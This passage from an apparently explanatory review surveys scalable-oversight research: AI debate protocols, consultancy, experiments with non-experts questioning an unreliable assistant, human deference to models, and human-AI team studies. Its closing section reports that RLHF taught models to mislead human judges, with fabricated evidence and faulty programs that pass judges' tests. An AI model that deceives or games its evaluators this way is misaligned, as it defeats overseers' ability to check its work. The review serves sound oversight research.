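1. One debater, the prover, splits the main claim into smaller claims.
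2. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues with that claim, until it reaches one that a person can judge.

The estimator no longer has to find the mistake. In the factoring example, she can give each claim a probability of about one half, and the prover would need to know something about the factors to show she is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for the kinds of problems they considered, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than he does.

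Some correct arguments also lose. An honest prover is sure to win only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, all true and necessary. If the estimator gives each step a probability of 99% and treats them as independent, the conclusion has a probability of only 37%, and the prover has to find a more stable argument or lose. The main theorem was wrong in an earlier version of the paper because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects this. The result is purely theoretical, so it is not yet known whether people or trained models can fill the estimator's role well.

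### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Later experiments on stories reported clearer benefits from debate, but they also changed what the judge could see and what debate was compared with. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) again used questions from QuALITY and human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. This time judges could not open the story and saw only what the debaters wrote and quoted. They could question the debaters and decided when to stop.

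Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates. In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single person argued for an answer assigned at random, and judges were right in 74% of 96 sessions. The difference was just large enough to be statistically significant. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, often because the judge could not get them to reveal the decisive passage, which an opponent in a debate can quote.

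These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Michael and colleagues showed that a judge who depends on a possibly dishonest expert does better when a second expert argues the other side. They did not test quotations alone, so their experiment cannot show whether the debaters' arguments added anything to the evidence.

Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons for the better outcome: debates could go on until the judge was satisfied, judges could ask questions, and judges had to rely on the debaters because they could not skim the story. Khan and colleagues' results make the first two less likely. In their experiment, human judges of three-round debates between models were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. Model judges did best after only one or two rounds. Hiding the story is therefore the most plausible reason, although debates between models may differ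 from debates between people.

Khan and colleagues, who used models as debaters, found larger benefits. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers. A model judge was right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. Michael and colleagues had found no advantage when GPT-4 debated, and had complained that it repeated quotations and rarely engaged with its opponent. Khan and colleagues had each debater write up to 16 versions of an argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Selecting arguments this way made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies.

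That result is encouraging because training also selects for what persuades the judge. But the experiment depended on a program that marked which quotations came from the story. Khan and colleagues noted that without it, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. The debaters were also ordinary commercial models trained to be honest, and they sometimes conceded when defending a wrong answer.

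In most of these experiments the judges had no opinion beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, about which judges often already had opinions. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested how much the benefit of debate depends on the debaters having a text the judge can't read. They ran nine kinds of tasks with models in every role, usually with a judge weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Where only the debaters could read a text, judges did better with debate than with no assistance, but worse than when they could read the text themselves. In mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters did, debate had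 little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. This fits the 2022 finding that most of the help came from the evidence.

Consultancy is also easy to beat, because the consultant has to argue for a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore tried open consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge for the answer it chooses. The judge was just as likely to believe the model when it was wrong as when it was right. When a second model argued against that answer, the judge noticed wrong answers much more often, but accepted right ones slightly less often.

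### When one critique was enough

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) returned to tasks on which the judge can see everything. A model wrote and defended a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A critic, played by the same model, was free to agree or disagree with the solution and gave its reasons. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct, and a program provided the ground truth. This setup was compared with open consultancy, which has no critic.

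They scored judges on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so that a judge could not do well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, and counted how often it had checked the matter for itself:

| Model and judge | Task | Change in score with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
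|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate significantly helped the first three pairs but did not help the last two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

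Pairs succeeded only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarizing them. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so this advantage alone was not enough. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's shorter account of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes one case of each kind. In the first, a program was supposed to construct a tree with $n$ points whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. It tested for impossible requests by checking whether $s$ was smaller than $n$, but the smallest possible sum is $2n-1$. The judge at first tried a few easy inputs and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a failing example, the judge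 worked through the case $n=3$, $s=3$, where the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program. In the other case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when $n=0$. The judge wrote a table of checks in which it wrongly credited the program with a special rule for zero, and dismissed the objection.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, the scores of the successful pairs did not measurably change, and the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. This shorter procedure of one answer, one critique and one verdict resembles the critique experiments of Saunders and colleagues more than a debate. The result also suggests that the arguments of April 2022 were unhelpful for some reason other than having only one round. In that experiment there was always an argument for each answer, so the judge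 could infer nothing from the fact that one existed. Here the critic could agree, so an objection was itself evidence that something was wrong.

In the successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's own, so the judge became about as accurate as the critic but not clearly more accurate. None of the critics was trying to mislead the judge, whereas Irving and colleagues had designed debate to work even when one side lies.

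## Non-experts answering hard questions with an unreliable chat assistant

In November 2022, Bowman and colleagues gave people a chat assistant that often made mistakes and let them question it however they liked, without the fixed procedure that determined what the judge saw in the debate experiments. They called this a trivial baseline for comparison with debate and other more elaborate methods. They mainly wanted to find out whether sandwiching was practical with the models of the time.

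### Two simplifications of sandwiching

In Cotra's design, non-experts adjust a model until they trust it to do a task well, and experts then check its work. Bowman and colleagues relaxed both requirements.

Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study could only talk to the model, not fine-tune it or look inside it, so their goal was to reach the right answers together with the model rather than to make it reliable by itself. The researchers argued that success under this restriction is nearly as strong evidence as success in the full design, because a developer could use the joint answers to train the model further. They did not try this, and such training would also pass on any mistakes the participants had accepted.

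The experiment used stored answers in place of experts, which made scoring inexpensive and exact but limited the questions to multiple-choice ones with one accepted answer. It also did not measure how well the model can do under careful expert supervision, as the full design does. Without that measurement, nobody can say how much of the possible improvement the non-experts achieved.

### The experiment

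The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. Surge AI, a data-labeling company, recruited ten participants. Five answered exam questions from MMLU, and five answered questions about stories and articles from QuALITY. Within each group, everyone answered the same 100 questions with the assistant, then a different 100 without it or any other outside help.

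The screen showed a chat window next to the question, its four options and a five-step confidence scale (25%, 42%, 60%, 80% and 100%). The assistant received the question only if the participant typed it in. A reset button wiped the conversation from the assistant's context but left it visible to the participant. The instructions recommended using the button because the assistant tended not to contradict itself, and one mistake tended to affect everything it wrote afterwards.

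For QuALITY, the assistant received the whole text at the start. Participants could scroll through and search the text, but after five minutes the program submitted whatever answer they had selected. MMLU had no time limit. In both tasks, the screen showed the right answer after each question.

The researchers also tested the model alone. In the simplest test, they gave it the question and options and counted the option letter with the highest probability as its answer. For MMLU, they also ran this test with five solved questions shown first. In the most elaborate method, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, a reward model picked the best attempt, and the model answered based on that attempt. On MMLU, this method also used the five solved questions.

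| Percentage of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone, average | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Participants alone, weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, after five solved questions | 61.9 | – |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the assistant, average | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Participants with the assistant, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
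| Published figure for experts or careful readers | 90.0 | 93.5 |

These results exclude one unusually strong performer from each group. The remaining participants scored an average of 18 percentage points higher with the assistant on MMLU and 28 points higher on QuALITY. They also beat the model's best method by about 10 points on both tests. All eight scored above 71% with the assistant, so the lead over the model did not depend on one or two people. In contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)* found that novices with access to language models did worse than the models alone on many tests.

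The figures in the last row are less comparable than they look. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) estimated expert performance at 89.8% using 95th-percentile scores on the original exams, such as 87% on the US medical licensing exam, and guesses where no data were available. The answer key is also imperfect, since *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.5% of the questions contain errors. The QuALITY figure comes from a majority vote among three careful readers, so it is best compared with the assisted vote of 86.0%, not the individual average.

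Bowman and colleagues took participants' higher scores than the model's as evidence that the model was somewhat misaligned, in their sense of the word, because people could get better answers out of it than it gave when asked directly. That inference is reasonable for QuALITY, where participants had little time to learn about the text on their own, but weaker for MMLU, where they already knew some of the answers.

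### How the weighted vote works

The vote combines the answers of the four remaining participants and gives more weight to confident ones. The researchers treated each person's confidence $c$ as the probability of the chosen option, and split the rest equally among the other three options. They then multiplied the four people's probabilities for each option and selected the option with the highest product. Choosing an option therefore raises its score, relative to each of the others, by a factor of

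$$w = \frac{c}{(1-c)/3} = \frac{3c}{1-c}$$

At 25% confidence the factor is 1, so a pure guess has no influence. It rises to about 2.2 at 42%, 4.5 at 60% and 12 at 80%. To avoid probabilities of zero, the researchers counted 100% as 99%, which gives a factor of 297.

Suppose Ann chooses B with 80% confidence, Ben chooses C with 60%, Cal chooses C with 42%, and Dee guesses A with 25%. Option B gets a factor of 12, C gets 4.5 × 2.2, or about 9.8, and A and D stay at 1. B wins, although more people chose C. A participant who is certain can even outvote two people who agree on another answer at 80%, whose combined factor is 12 × 12, or 144.

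Voting raised the MMLU score by about 9 points without the assistant, but by less than 3 with it. On QuALITY, the gain was only 1 point without the assistant and 9 with it. Voting corrects mistakes that people make separately but not ones they share, so one possible explanation is that the assistant gave the MMLU participants the same false facts, while the QuALITY participants, who could check the text, made more varied mistakes. With only 100 questions per condition, though, some of the difference may be due to chance.

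### Confident mistakes

With the assistant, the vote reached its maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct. About 16 were wrong, compared with the one expected from a well-calibrated vote, and these made up most of the vote's 22 mistakes. On QuALITY, the vote reached maximum confidence on 89 questions and was right on 88% of them, so about 11 of its 14 mistakes came with maximum confidence. A developer who kept only the most confident answers as training data would have kept most of the errors.

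The formula probably causes part of this overconfidence. If three people choose the same option at 80% and the fourth guesses, the formula gives that option a combined probability of 99.8%. That would be right if the three had reached their views independently, but they had all questioned the same assistant.

With the assistant, participants' confidence matched their accuracy less closely on MMLU but more closely on QuALITY. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly too cautious to somewhat overconfident. On QuALITY, confidence rose from 38% to 75% and accuracy from 49% to 77%, so participants who had badly underrated themselves ended up with about the right level of confidence. The calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the five steps of the scale, doubled from 6 to 12 points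 on MMLU and fell from 17 to 7 on QuALITY. This makes sense if people judge an assistant better when they have a text to check it against.

### How participants questioned the assistant

For each MMLU question, participants exchanged an average of 10.9 messages with the assistant and reset it an average of two times. On the timed QuALITY task, the averages were 6.3 messages and 0.1 resets. Bowman and colleagues described the participants' strategies from their notes and the transcripts, but did not measure how much each strategy helped.

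On MMLU, participants often asked the assistant for facts and definitions before asking for an answer. One wrote that this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". Bowman and colleagues linked this to earlier research in which people and AI systems did worse together when the system gave its answer before the person had tried the question.

In one transcript, a participant used the assistant to find the legal name of a restriction in a deed, under which buyers of some farmland could build only single-family houses on lots of at least two acres. The assistant first called it a "restrictive covenant", which was not one of the four options. The participant reset the assistant, asked what several of the options meant, and then asked which one described a limit on lot size and type of dwelling. The assistant answered "negative covenant". After another reset, the participant pasted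 in the whole scenario with all four options and got the same answer, which was correct.

Participants turned each answer option into a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation between questions, to check for inconsistencies. They learned to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They also asked it to work through problems step by step, because this could lead it to the right answer. The assistant usually accepted corrections, which helped when the participant was right, but it also went along with participants' misunderstandings.

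For QuALITY, participants' favorite method was to ask the assistant for a quotation that contained the answer and then search the text for it. Even without a quotation, an unusual term such as "radium gun" could lead them to the right passage. Some participants built confirmed facts into their next question, asking why a character was not at a party instead of whether he was there. Participants found the assistant less reliable and more likely to invent details on questions of interpretation, such as the message of a story.

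Some of the assistant's mistakes were easy to spot. In one QuALITY conversation, a participant asked whether a space captain ever gets mugged, as one of the answer options claimed. The assistant said yes, but then described the captain's revenge on a pirate without mentioning a mugging. The participant rejected that option and chose the correct one.

One participant wrongly answered an MMLU question about which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. The stored answer was authoritarian. The participant tested two options as true-or-false statements, resetting the conversation between them, and the assistant called both false, including the correct one. It said in one reply that democratic leadership had produced the most work, and in the other that a "participative" style had done better than both authoritarian and democratic leadership. These replies conflict, but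 someone who does not know the study could easily take "participative" to mean democratic. The participant chose democratic. Resetting the conversation removes the assistant's earlier messages but does not correct mistakes the model learned in training.

The instructions for QuALITY had already suggested some of these strategies: asking for quotations and checking them with a search, requesting arguments for and against each option, and resetting the assistant several times. The MMLU group received a slightly different version. The notes are therefore better evidence that participants found this advice useful than that they would have worked it out alone.

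### How the design could have affected the results

Bowman and colleagues did not conclude that this kind of conversation would be good enough to supervise more capable systems, partly because participants made confident mistakes and the format was artificial. They also noted that conversation elicits only the information a model produces when asked, which may be less than it has learned. Several other reasons concerned the experiment's design, which could have made the assistant look more or less helpful than it was.

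The reported results exclude the strongest person in each group, which makes the assistant look more helpful. The size of this effect depends on how those two people scored with the assistant, which the paper does not report. If they scored the same with it as without it, including them would reduce the average gain from 18 to about 15 points on MMLU and from 28 to about 23 on QuALITY, which would still be large gains. The exclusion probably also made assisted participants look worse compared with the model alone, because the two strong performers would likely have raised the assisted scores.

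Seeing the right answer after each question showed participants which strategies worked and when to trust the assistant. People supervising a model on questions without known answers wouldn't have this feedback, so the assisted scores probably overstate how well they would do. Bowman and colleagues revealed the answers to encourage participants to try different strategies. They doubted that this taught participants anything about later questions, because the subjects varied so much. Accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. This is evidence against slow, steady learning, but participants could have learned what they needed in the first ten or twenty questions. The researchers proposed letting people practice on a different task in future experiments.

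Participants always answered the assisted questions first, so they had more practice by the time they worked alone. Bowman and colleagues noted that this should raise the unassisted scores and make the assistant's benefit look smaller. Fatigue could have the opposite effect, since people who have just answered 100 questions with help may put less effort into the next 100 without it. Having half of each group start without the assistant would have balanced both effects.

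The small samples, with four people per test and 100 questions per condition, make the results less certain but don't bias them in a particular direction. The four participants gave 400 answers in each condition, but to the same 100 questions, and people tend to find the same questions hard. *Adding Error Bars to Evals (2024)* explains why related answers need wider margins of error, which can be more than three times as large as those that treat the answers as unrelated. The standard error of a 75% score would be about 4 points if the participants' mistakes overlapped completely and about 2 if they were unrelated. These figures are rough because *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals (2025)* warns against the usual formula when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. Even so, the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the whole 10-point lead over the model. The calculation does not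 account for the choice of participants, and another four might have used the assistant less well.

Surge AI paid participants at least $20 an hour, whether or not their answers were right. Careless work on the unassisted questions would make the assistant look more helpful, while accepting its mistakes without checking could make it look less helpful. However, the instructions set a target of 80% or 90% correct, and Bowman and colleagues reported that everyone made a serious effort and sent several pages of comments.

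Recchia and colleagues later tested a reward in a similar experiment with 192 people. They told half of them about a possible £6 bonus and found no significant effect on accuracy. The bonus depended on whether the model could answer new questions better by imitating how the participant had questioned it, so the result is weak evidence about paying people for each right answer. Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier reported an MMLU score of 34.5% for crowd workers without special training, though Bowman and colleagues believed that nobody had tried the test on people before. Bowman and colleagues' participants averaged 57.2% without assistance, which suggests they were trying.

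## Whether the assisted participants checked the model or deferred to it

Bowman and colleagues' participants scored higher with the assistant than either they or the model did alone. People can achieve this by questioning a model well enough to catch its mistakes, but they can also achieve it without catching any. Someone could answer the questions she knows and accept the model's answers to the rest. She would beat her unaided score because the model correctly answers some questions she cannot, and she would beat the model's score because she knows the answers to some questions it gets wrong. On the questions she cannot answer, she defers to the model, accepting its answers without an independent reason to think them correct. Deference therefore provides no supervision on those questions, which are the ones that matter for scalable oversight.

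### What the transcripts show

Recchia and colleagues obtained the 2022 transcripts from Bowman and colleagues, together with transcripts from a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. They compared how many messages participants had sent before right and wrong answers:

| Task | Messages before a right answer | Messages before a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.52 | 5.60 |
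| MMLU, repeat | 3.61 | 5.80 |
| QuALITY, original | 4.53 | 4.54 |
| QuALITY, repeat | 4.35 | 4.59 |

The differences on MMLU are statistically significant, and those on QuALITY are not. In the original MMLU data, each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. At that rate, someone with an 80% chance of being right after one message would have about a 74% chance after six. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. It was lower when they had reset the conversation at least once, although resetting was one of the recommended ways to catch the assistant's mistakes.

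Recchia and colleagues suggested that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, and that this probably contributed to the good results on MMLU. But people may also have talked longer because a question was hard, in which case the long conversations could have been very useful. For example, a participant might use eight messages to raise her chances of answering a hard question correctly from 30% to 65%, and still do worse than on an easy question she answers immediately.

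On either reading, participants got many of the easy questions right without needing the assistant. It is unclear whether the long conversations achieved more than accepting the model's first reply would have. Four people answered each question, so one could compare long and short conversations about the same question, but Recchia and colleagues do not report such a comparison. Participants sent about five messages per MMLU question on average, so they were usually trying to do more than defer to the model's first answer, whether or not the extra messages helped.

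### How much deference could explain

A rough calculation shows what score deference could produce. It is only an illustration, and neither research team made it. Assume that people know the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guess at random among the four options on the rest. Their unaided accuracy on MMLU was 57.2%, so

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.572$$

which gives $k = 0.43$. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they do not know, and the model is right with probability $m$, their accuracy becomes

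$$k + (1-k)\,m$$

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Share of answers people know ($k$) | 43% | 31% |
| Model's accuracy when asked directly ($m$) | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Accuracy predicted from deference | 76% | 72% |
| Actual accuracy with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The MMLU prediction is almost exactly right, but it depends on the strong assumptions that people know when they know an answer and that the model does as well on the questions they don't know as on the others. Deference would give a lower score if the same questions are hard for both, or if people have partial knowledge. For example, if people can rule out some options and so guess correctly 40% of the time when unsure, then they fully know only 29% of the answers, and deference predicts a score of about 70%, which is lower than their actual score.

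Participants often asked the assistant to reason step by step, and the model reached 65.6% on MMLU with the researchers' most elaborate prompting. Assuming that participants deferred to a model that accurate raises their predicted score to 80%. The close match therefore shows that deference can explain the MMLU result, but not that it is the right explanation.

On QuALITY, participants scored about 5 points above the score expected from deference. By itself, this is weak evidence that they checked the model, because small samples could produce much of the difference and deferring to the model's best method would give 77%. But the expected score is probably too high for this task. A model in the original QuALITY study scored 43% from the questions and options alone. If people who have not found the answer can also guess that well, deference would give only 63%.

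Recchia and colleagues also thought the strategy would have been of little use on QuALITY, because five minutes was too short for anyone to read the whole story and learn the answer. But participants could search the text for a passage the assistant had mentioned. The case that they checked the model is therefore much stronger for QuALITY than for MMLU, where they could mostly only compare the model's statements with one another.

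### Two experiments on unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues then ran experiments on topics that few participants knew. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They got 55% right unaided, slightly better than guessing. They then questioned a version of GPT-3.5, using advice based on the strategies of the 2022 participants. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right on exactly three of each person's four.

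Participants were right 71% of the time after these conversations. They would have scored significantly better, 75%, if they had accepted the model's original answer to every question. Recchia and colleagues report that participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. The participants' overall score implies that they also gave about 100 wrong answers where the model had been right.

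In 20 of those 72 successes, the model simply gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants drew out contradictions, combined several pieces of information, or did both. Bowman and colleagues had hoped for this kind of checking, but it was too rare to make up for the good answers that participants rejected. When participants felt before the conversation that they were doing better than guessing, they were right only 60% of the time, so they would have done better to trust the model in those cases too.

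Half of the participants could also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. This group scored 73% and the other half 69%, but the arguments had no statistically significant effect on the improvement in accuracy. However, they helped on the questions the model had got wrong, without a matching loss on those it had got right. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The result agrees with Kenton and colleagues' finding that an opposing argument helps model judges notice wrong answers.

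The group without arguments nevertheless gave more accurate probabilities. Recchia and colleagues explained that this group trusted the model more, and the model was usually right. An average over all questions can thus favor people who defer over people who are better at noticing mistakes.

The second experiment gave people more time and a way to check. It had 106 freelancers, each of whom answered 48 questions over several weeks for at least $840. The subjects were similar, with surgery in place of general medicine. For each question, participants followed the same steps:

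1. They gave a probability for each of the two answers.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always, and revised their probabilities.
3. They searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems.
4. They gave their final probabilities.

Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. These participants were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants who each spent about 16 hours searching (48 sessions of 20 minutes) did no better on average than if they had accepted every answer. Experts who reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

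The searches also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. One participant wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Others found nothing that contradicted the answer and took that as a sign it was right. The effect persisted in a second wave of the experiment, which paid participants a $15 bonus for each right answer.

Recchia and colleagues attributed the increase in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. A related tendency, automation bias, is to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Knowing that a model is usually right justifies trusting it before the search, but not becoming more confident afterward. A search that turns up nothing useful should leave confidence unchanged, and people who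 weigh evidence correctly should on average become less confident in wrong answers. However, GPT-4 was wrong on just 12 questions, and the web may have been unusually misleading about those, which could have made the increase reasonable.

Ten more people answered the questions with web searches but no AI, and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores varied much less among people who saw GPT-4's answers, as expected if people mostly follow the same source. The web-search group was small and not randomly assigned, so this is only weak evidence that seeing the answers lowered the best researchers' scores as well as raising those of the worst.

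### Research on teams of people and AI

Researchers outside AI safety had already found that people accept bad advice from AI systems. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave participants help from an AI that was about as accurate as the participants were. The help improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

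Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. Teams tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. Recchia and colleagues note that the experiments from the last two years of that period showed no overall effect in either direction.

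*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a review that AI agents carry out and keep updating, covers 420 papers and finds that human-AI teams do better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. This is compatible with the earlier review, because a team can do better than its human members and still do worse than its AI. The assisted participants in 2022 did better than both people alone and the model alone, even on QuALITY, where the model alone did better than the participants did without it. This is unusual, and perhaps happened because they had a text to check.

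Later studies tested which kinds of help lead people to rely on AI too much. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. They compared nine versions of an AI assistant with no assistance, on sentences about which the AI was unsure. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, also used questions on which their model had low confidence. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used 3,957 questions on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans, with 416 raters. The table gives the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no help:

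| Study | What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quotations | +8 | +3 (not significant) |
| Jain and colleagues | The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | +15 | Significantly worse |
| Xu and colleagues | Two likely answers, with explanations | +17 | +5 (not significant) |
| Shi and colleagues | Up to three possible answers, with reasons | +7 | −16 |
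| Shi and colleagues | Smaller subtasks, many already filled in | +12 | −14 |

People gained most from seeing the AI's answers when those answers were right, but in two of the three studies they became unable to correct many of its mistakes. This hardly showed in the overall scores in Shi and colleagues' experiment, which were 62.5% without help, 61.7% with possible answers and 64.5% with subtasks. The researchers caution that these differences between conditions don't prove that the help had an effect. On two of the eight datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone, but the assistants could not.

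Offering alternatives did not reliably make people choose among them. Shi and colleagues showed the possible answers in random order and hid the model's confidence. When the model's top answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, raters who picked from the list still chose the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another.

In Jain and colleagues' study, showing raters evidence without a verdict had the best balance. This is similar to how the QuALITY participants used quotations. But when the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, evidence no longer improved accuracy, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it.

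### Why deference is the harder comparison

A method can outscore both unaided people and the unaided model without anyone checking the model's answers, so those comparisons cannot establish that oversight took place. A better test compares the method's score with what people would score by accepting every answer from the model, and by answering the questions they know and deferring to the model on the rest. Calculating the score for the second strategy requires people's unaided answers to the same questions, which the 2022 experiment lacked because participants answered different questions with and without the assistant.

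Many debate experiments used an easier baseline, ordinary consultancy, in which a judge who always defers to the model scores only 50%. In open consultancy, the same judge would do as well as the model. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges of a leading model had done better with an oversight method than with open consultancy. In later experiments by Elasky and colleagues, debate did better than open consultancy, but the judges were models. Open consultancy could also be made a harder baseline, since the 2024 proposal that introduced it also included training the model to persuade its judge.

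A judge's advantage over deference depends on two quantities:

$$\text{advantage} = \text{mistakes corrected} - \text{right answers rejected}$$

In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, participants corrected the model's wrong answers on about 9% of all questions and rejected its right answers on about another 13%, which is why they scored 4 points lower than the model alone.

The test gets harder as models improve. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge can improve on it by at most 5 points. If she catches every mistake but rejects 6% of its right answers, she does worse than the model alone. People's own knowledge also helps less once the model can supply nearly all of it. A judge who accepts every answer scores 95% overall but zero on the questions the model got wrong, so researchers should report the score on those questions separately.

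## What the early experiments left untested

The experiments of 2021 and 2022 left three situations partly or wholly untested. A judge who improves on a model's answers today may not do so after developers have trained the model on her verdicts, or when the model is far more capable than she is. On tasks where experts disagree about the right answer, nobody can say whether she has improved on the model's answers. Later research has begun to fill these gaps.

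### Training against the judge's verdicts

Developers want better judgments mainly so that they can train models on them, but this training changes the outputs that judges see. A model that learns to produce whatever a judge approves will also learn to produce the mistakes the judge overlooks, so the judge may be less accurate after this training than before it.

In the book study, Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to summarize single pieces of a book, with feedback from labelers who saw only a small part of the text. People who had read the whole books provided an unusually good check, rating the larger model's summaries higher after reinforcement learning than after imitation. This suggests that the training improved the summaries and not only their appeal to the labelers, although the reinforcement learning models also had more data. Nobody measured whether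 the remaining mistakes had become harder to notice.

The critique study trained its model only by imitation and did not use the assisted labelers' ratings to train any model. The assistant that Bowman and colleagues used had already been trained with RLHF, but the participants' answers did not affect its training. The closest thing to pressure on the judges came from people, such as the labelers who planted flaws in summaries and the writers who earned more when a judge chose their wrong answer.

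Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how accurately people judged models' work before and after RLHF. The models either answered two-option questions about QuALITY stories, giving an argument for each answer, or wrote programs for difficult coding problems. The story questions were used with two reward models, one trained to imitate people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other trained on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, the researchers rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a trial had shown that people mostly check code with a few simple tests of their own.

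The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the story answers, with three minutes and the full text for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes and the ability to run them. Judges did not know whether an output came from before or after training:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
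| Stories, verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. Judges checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so the judges were not getting lazier. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a judge wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

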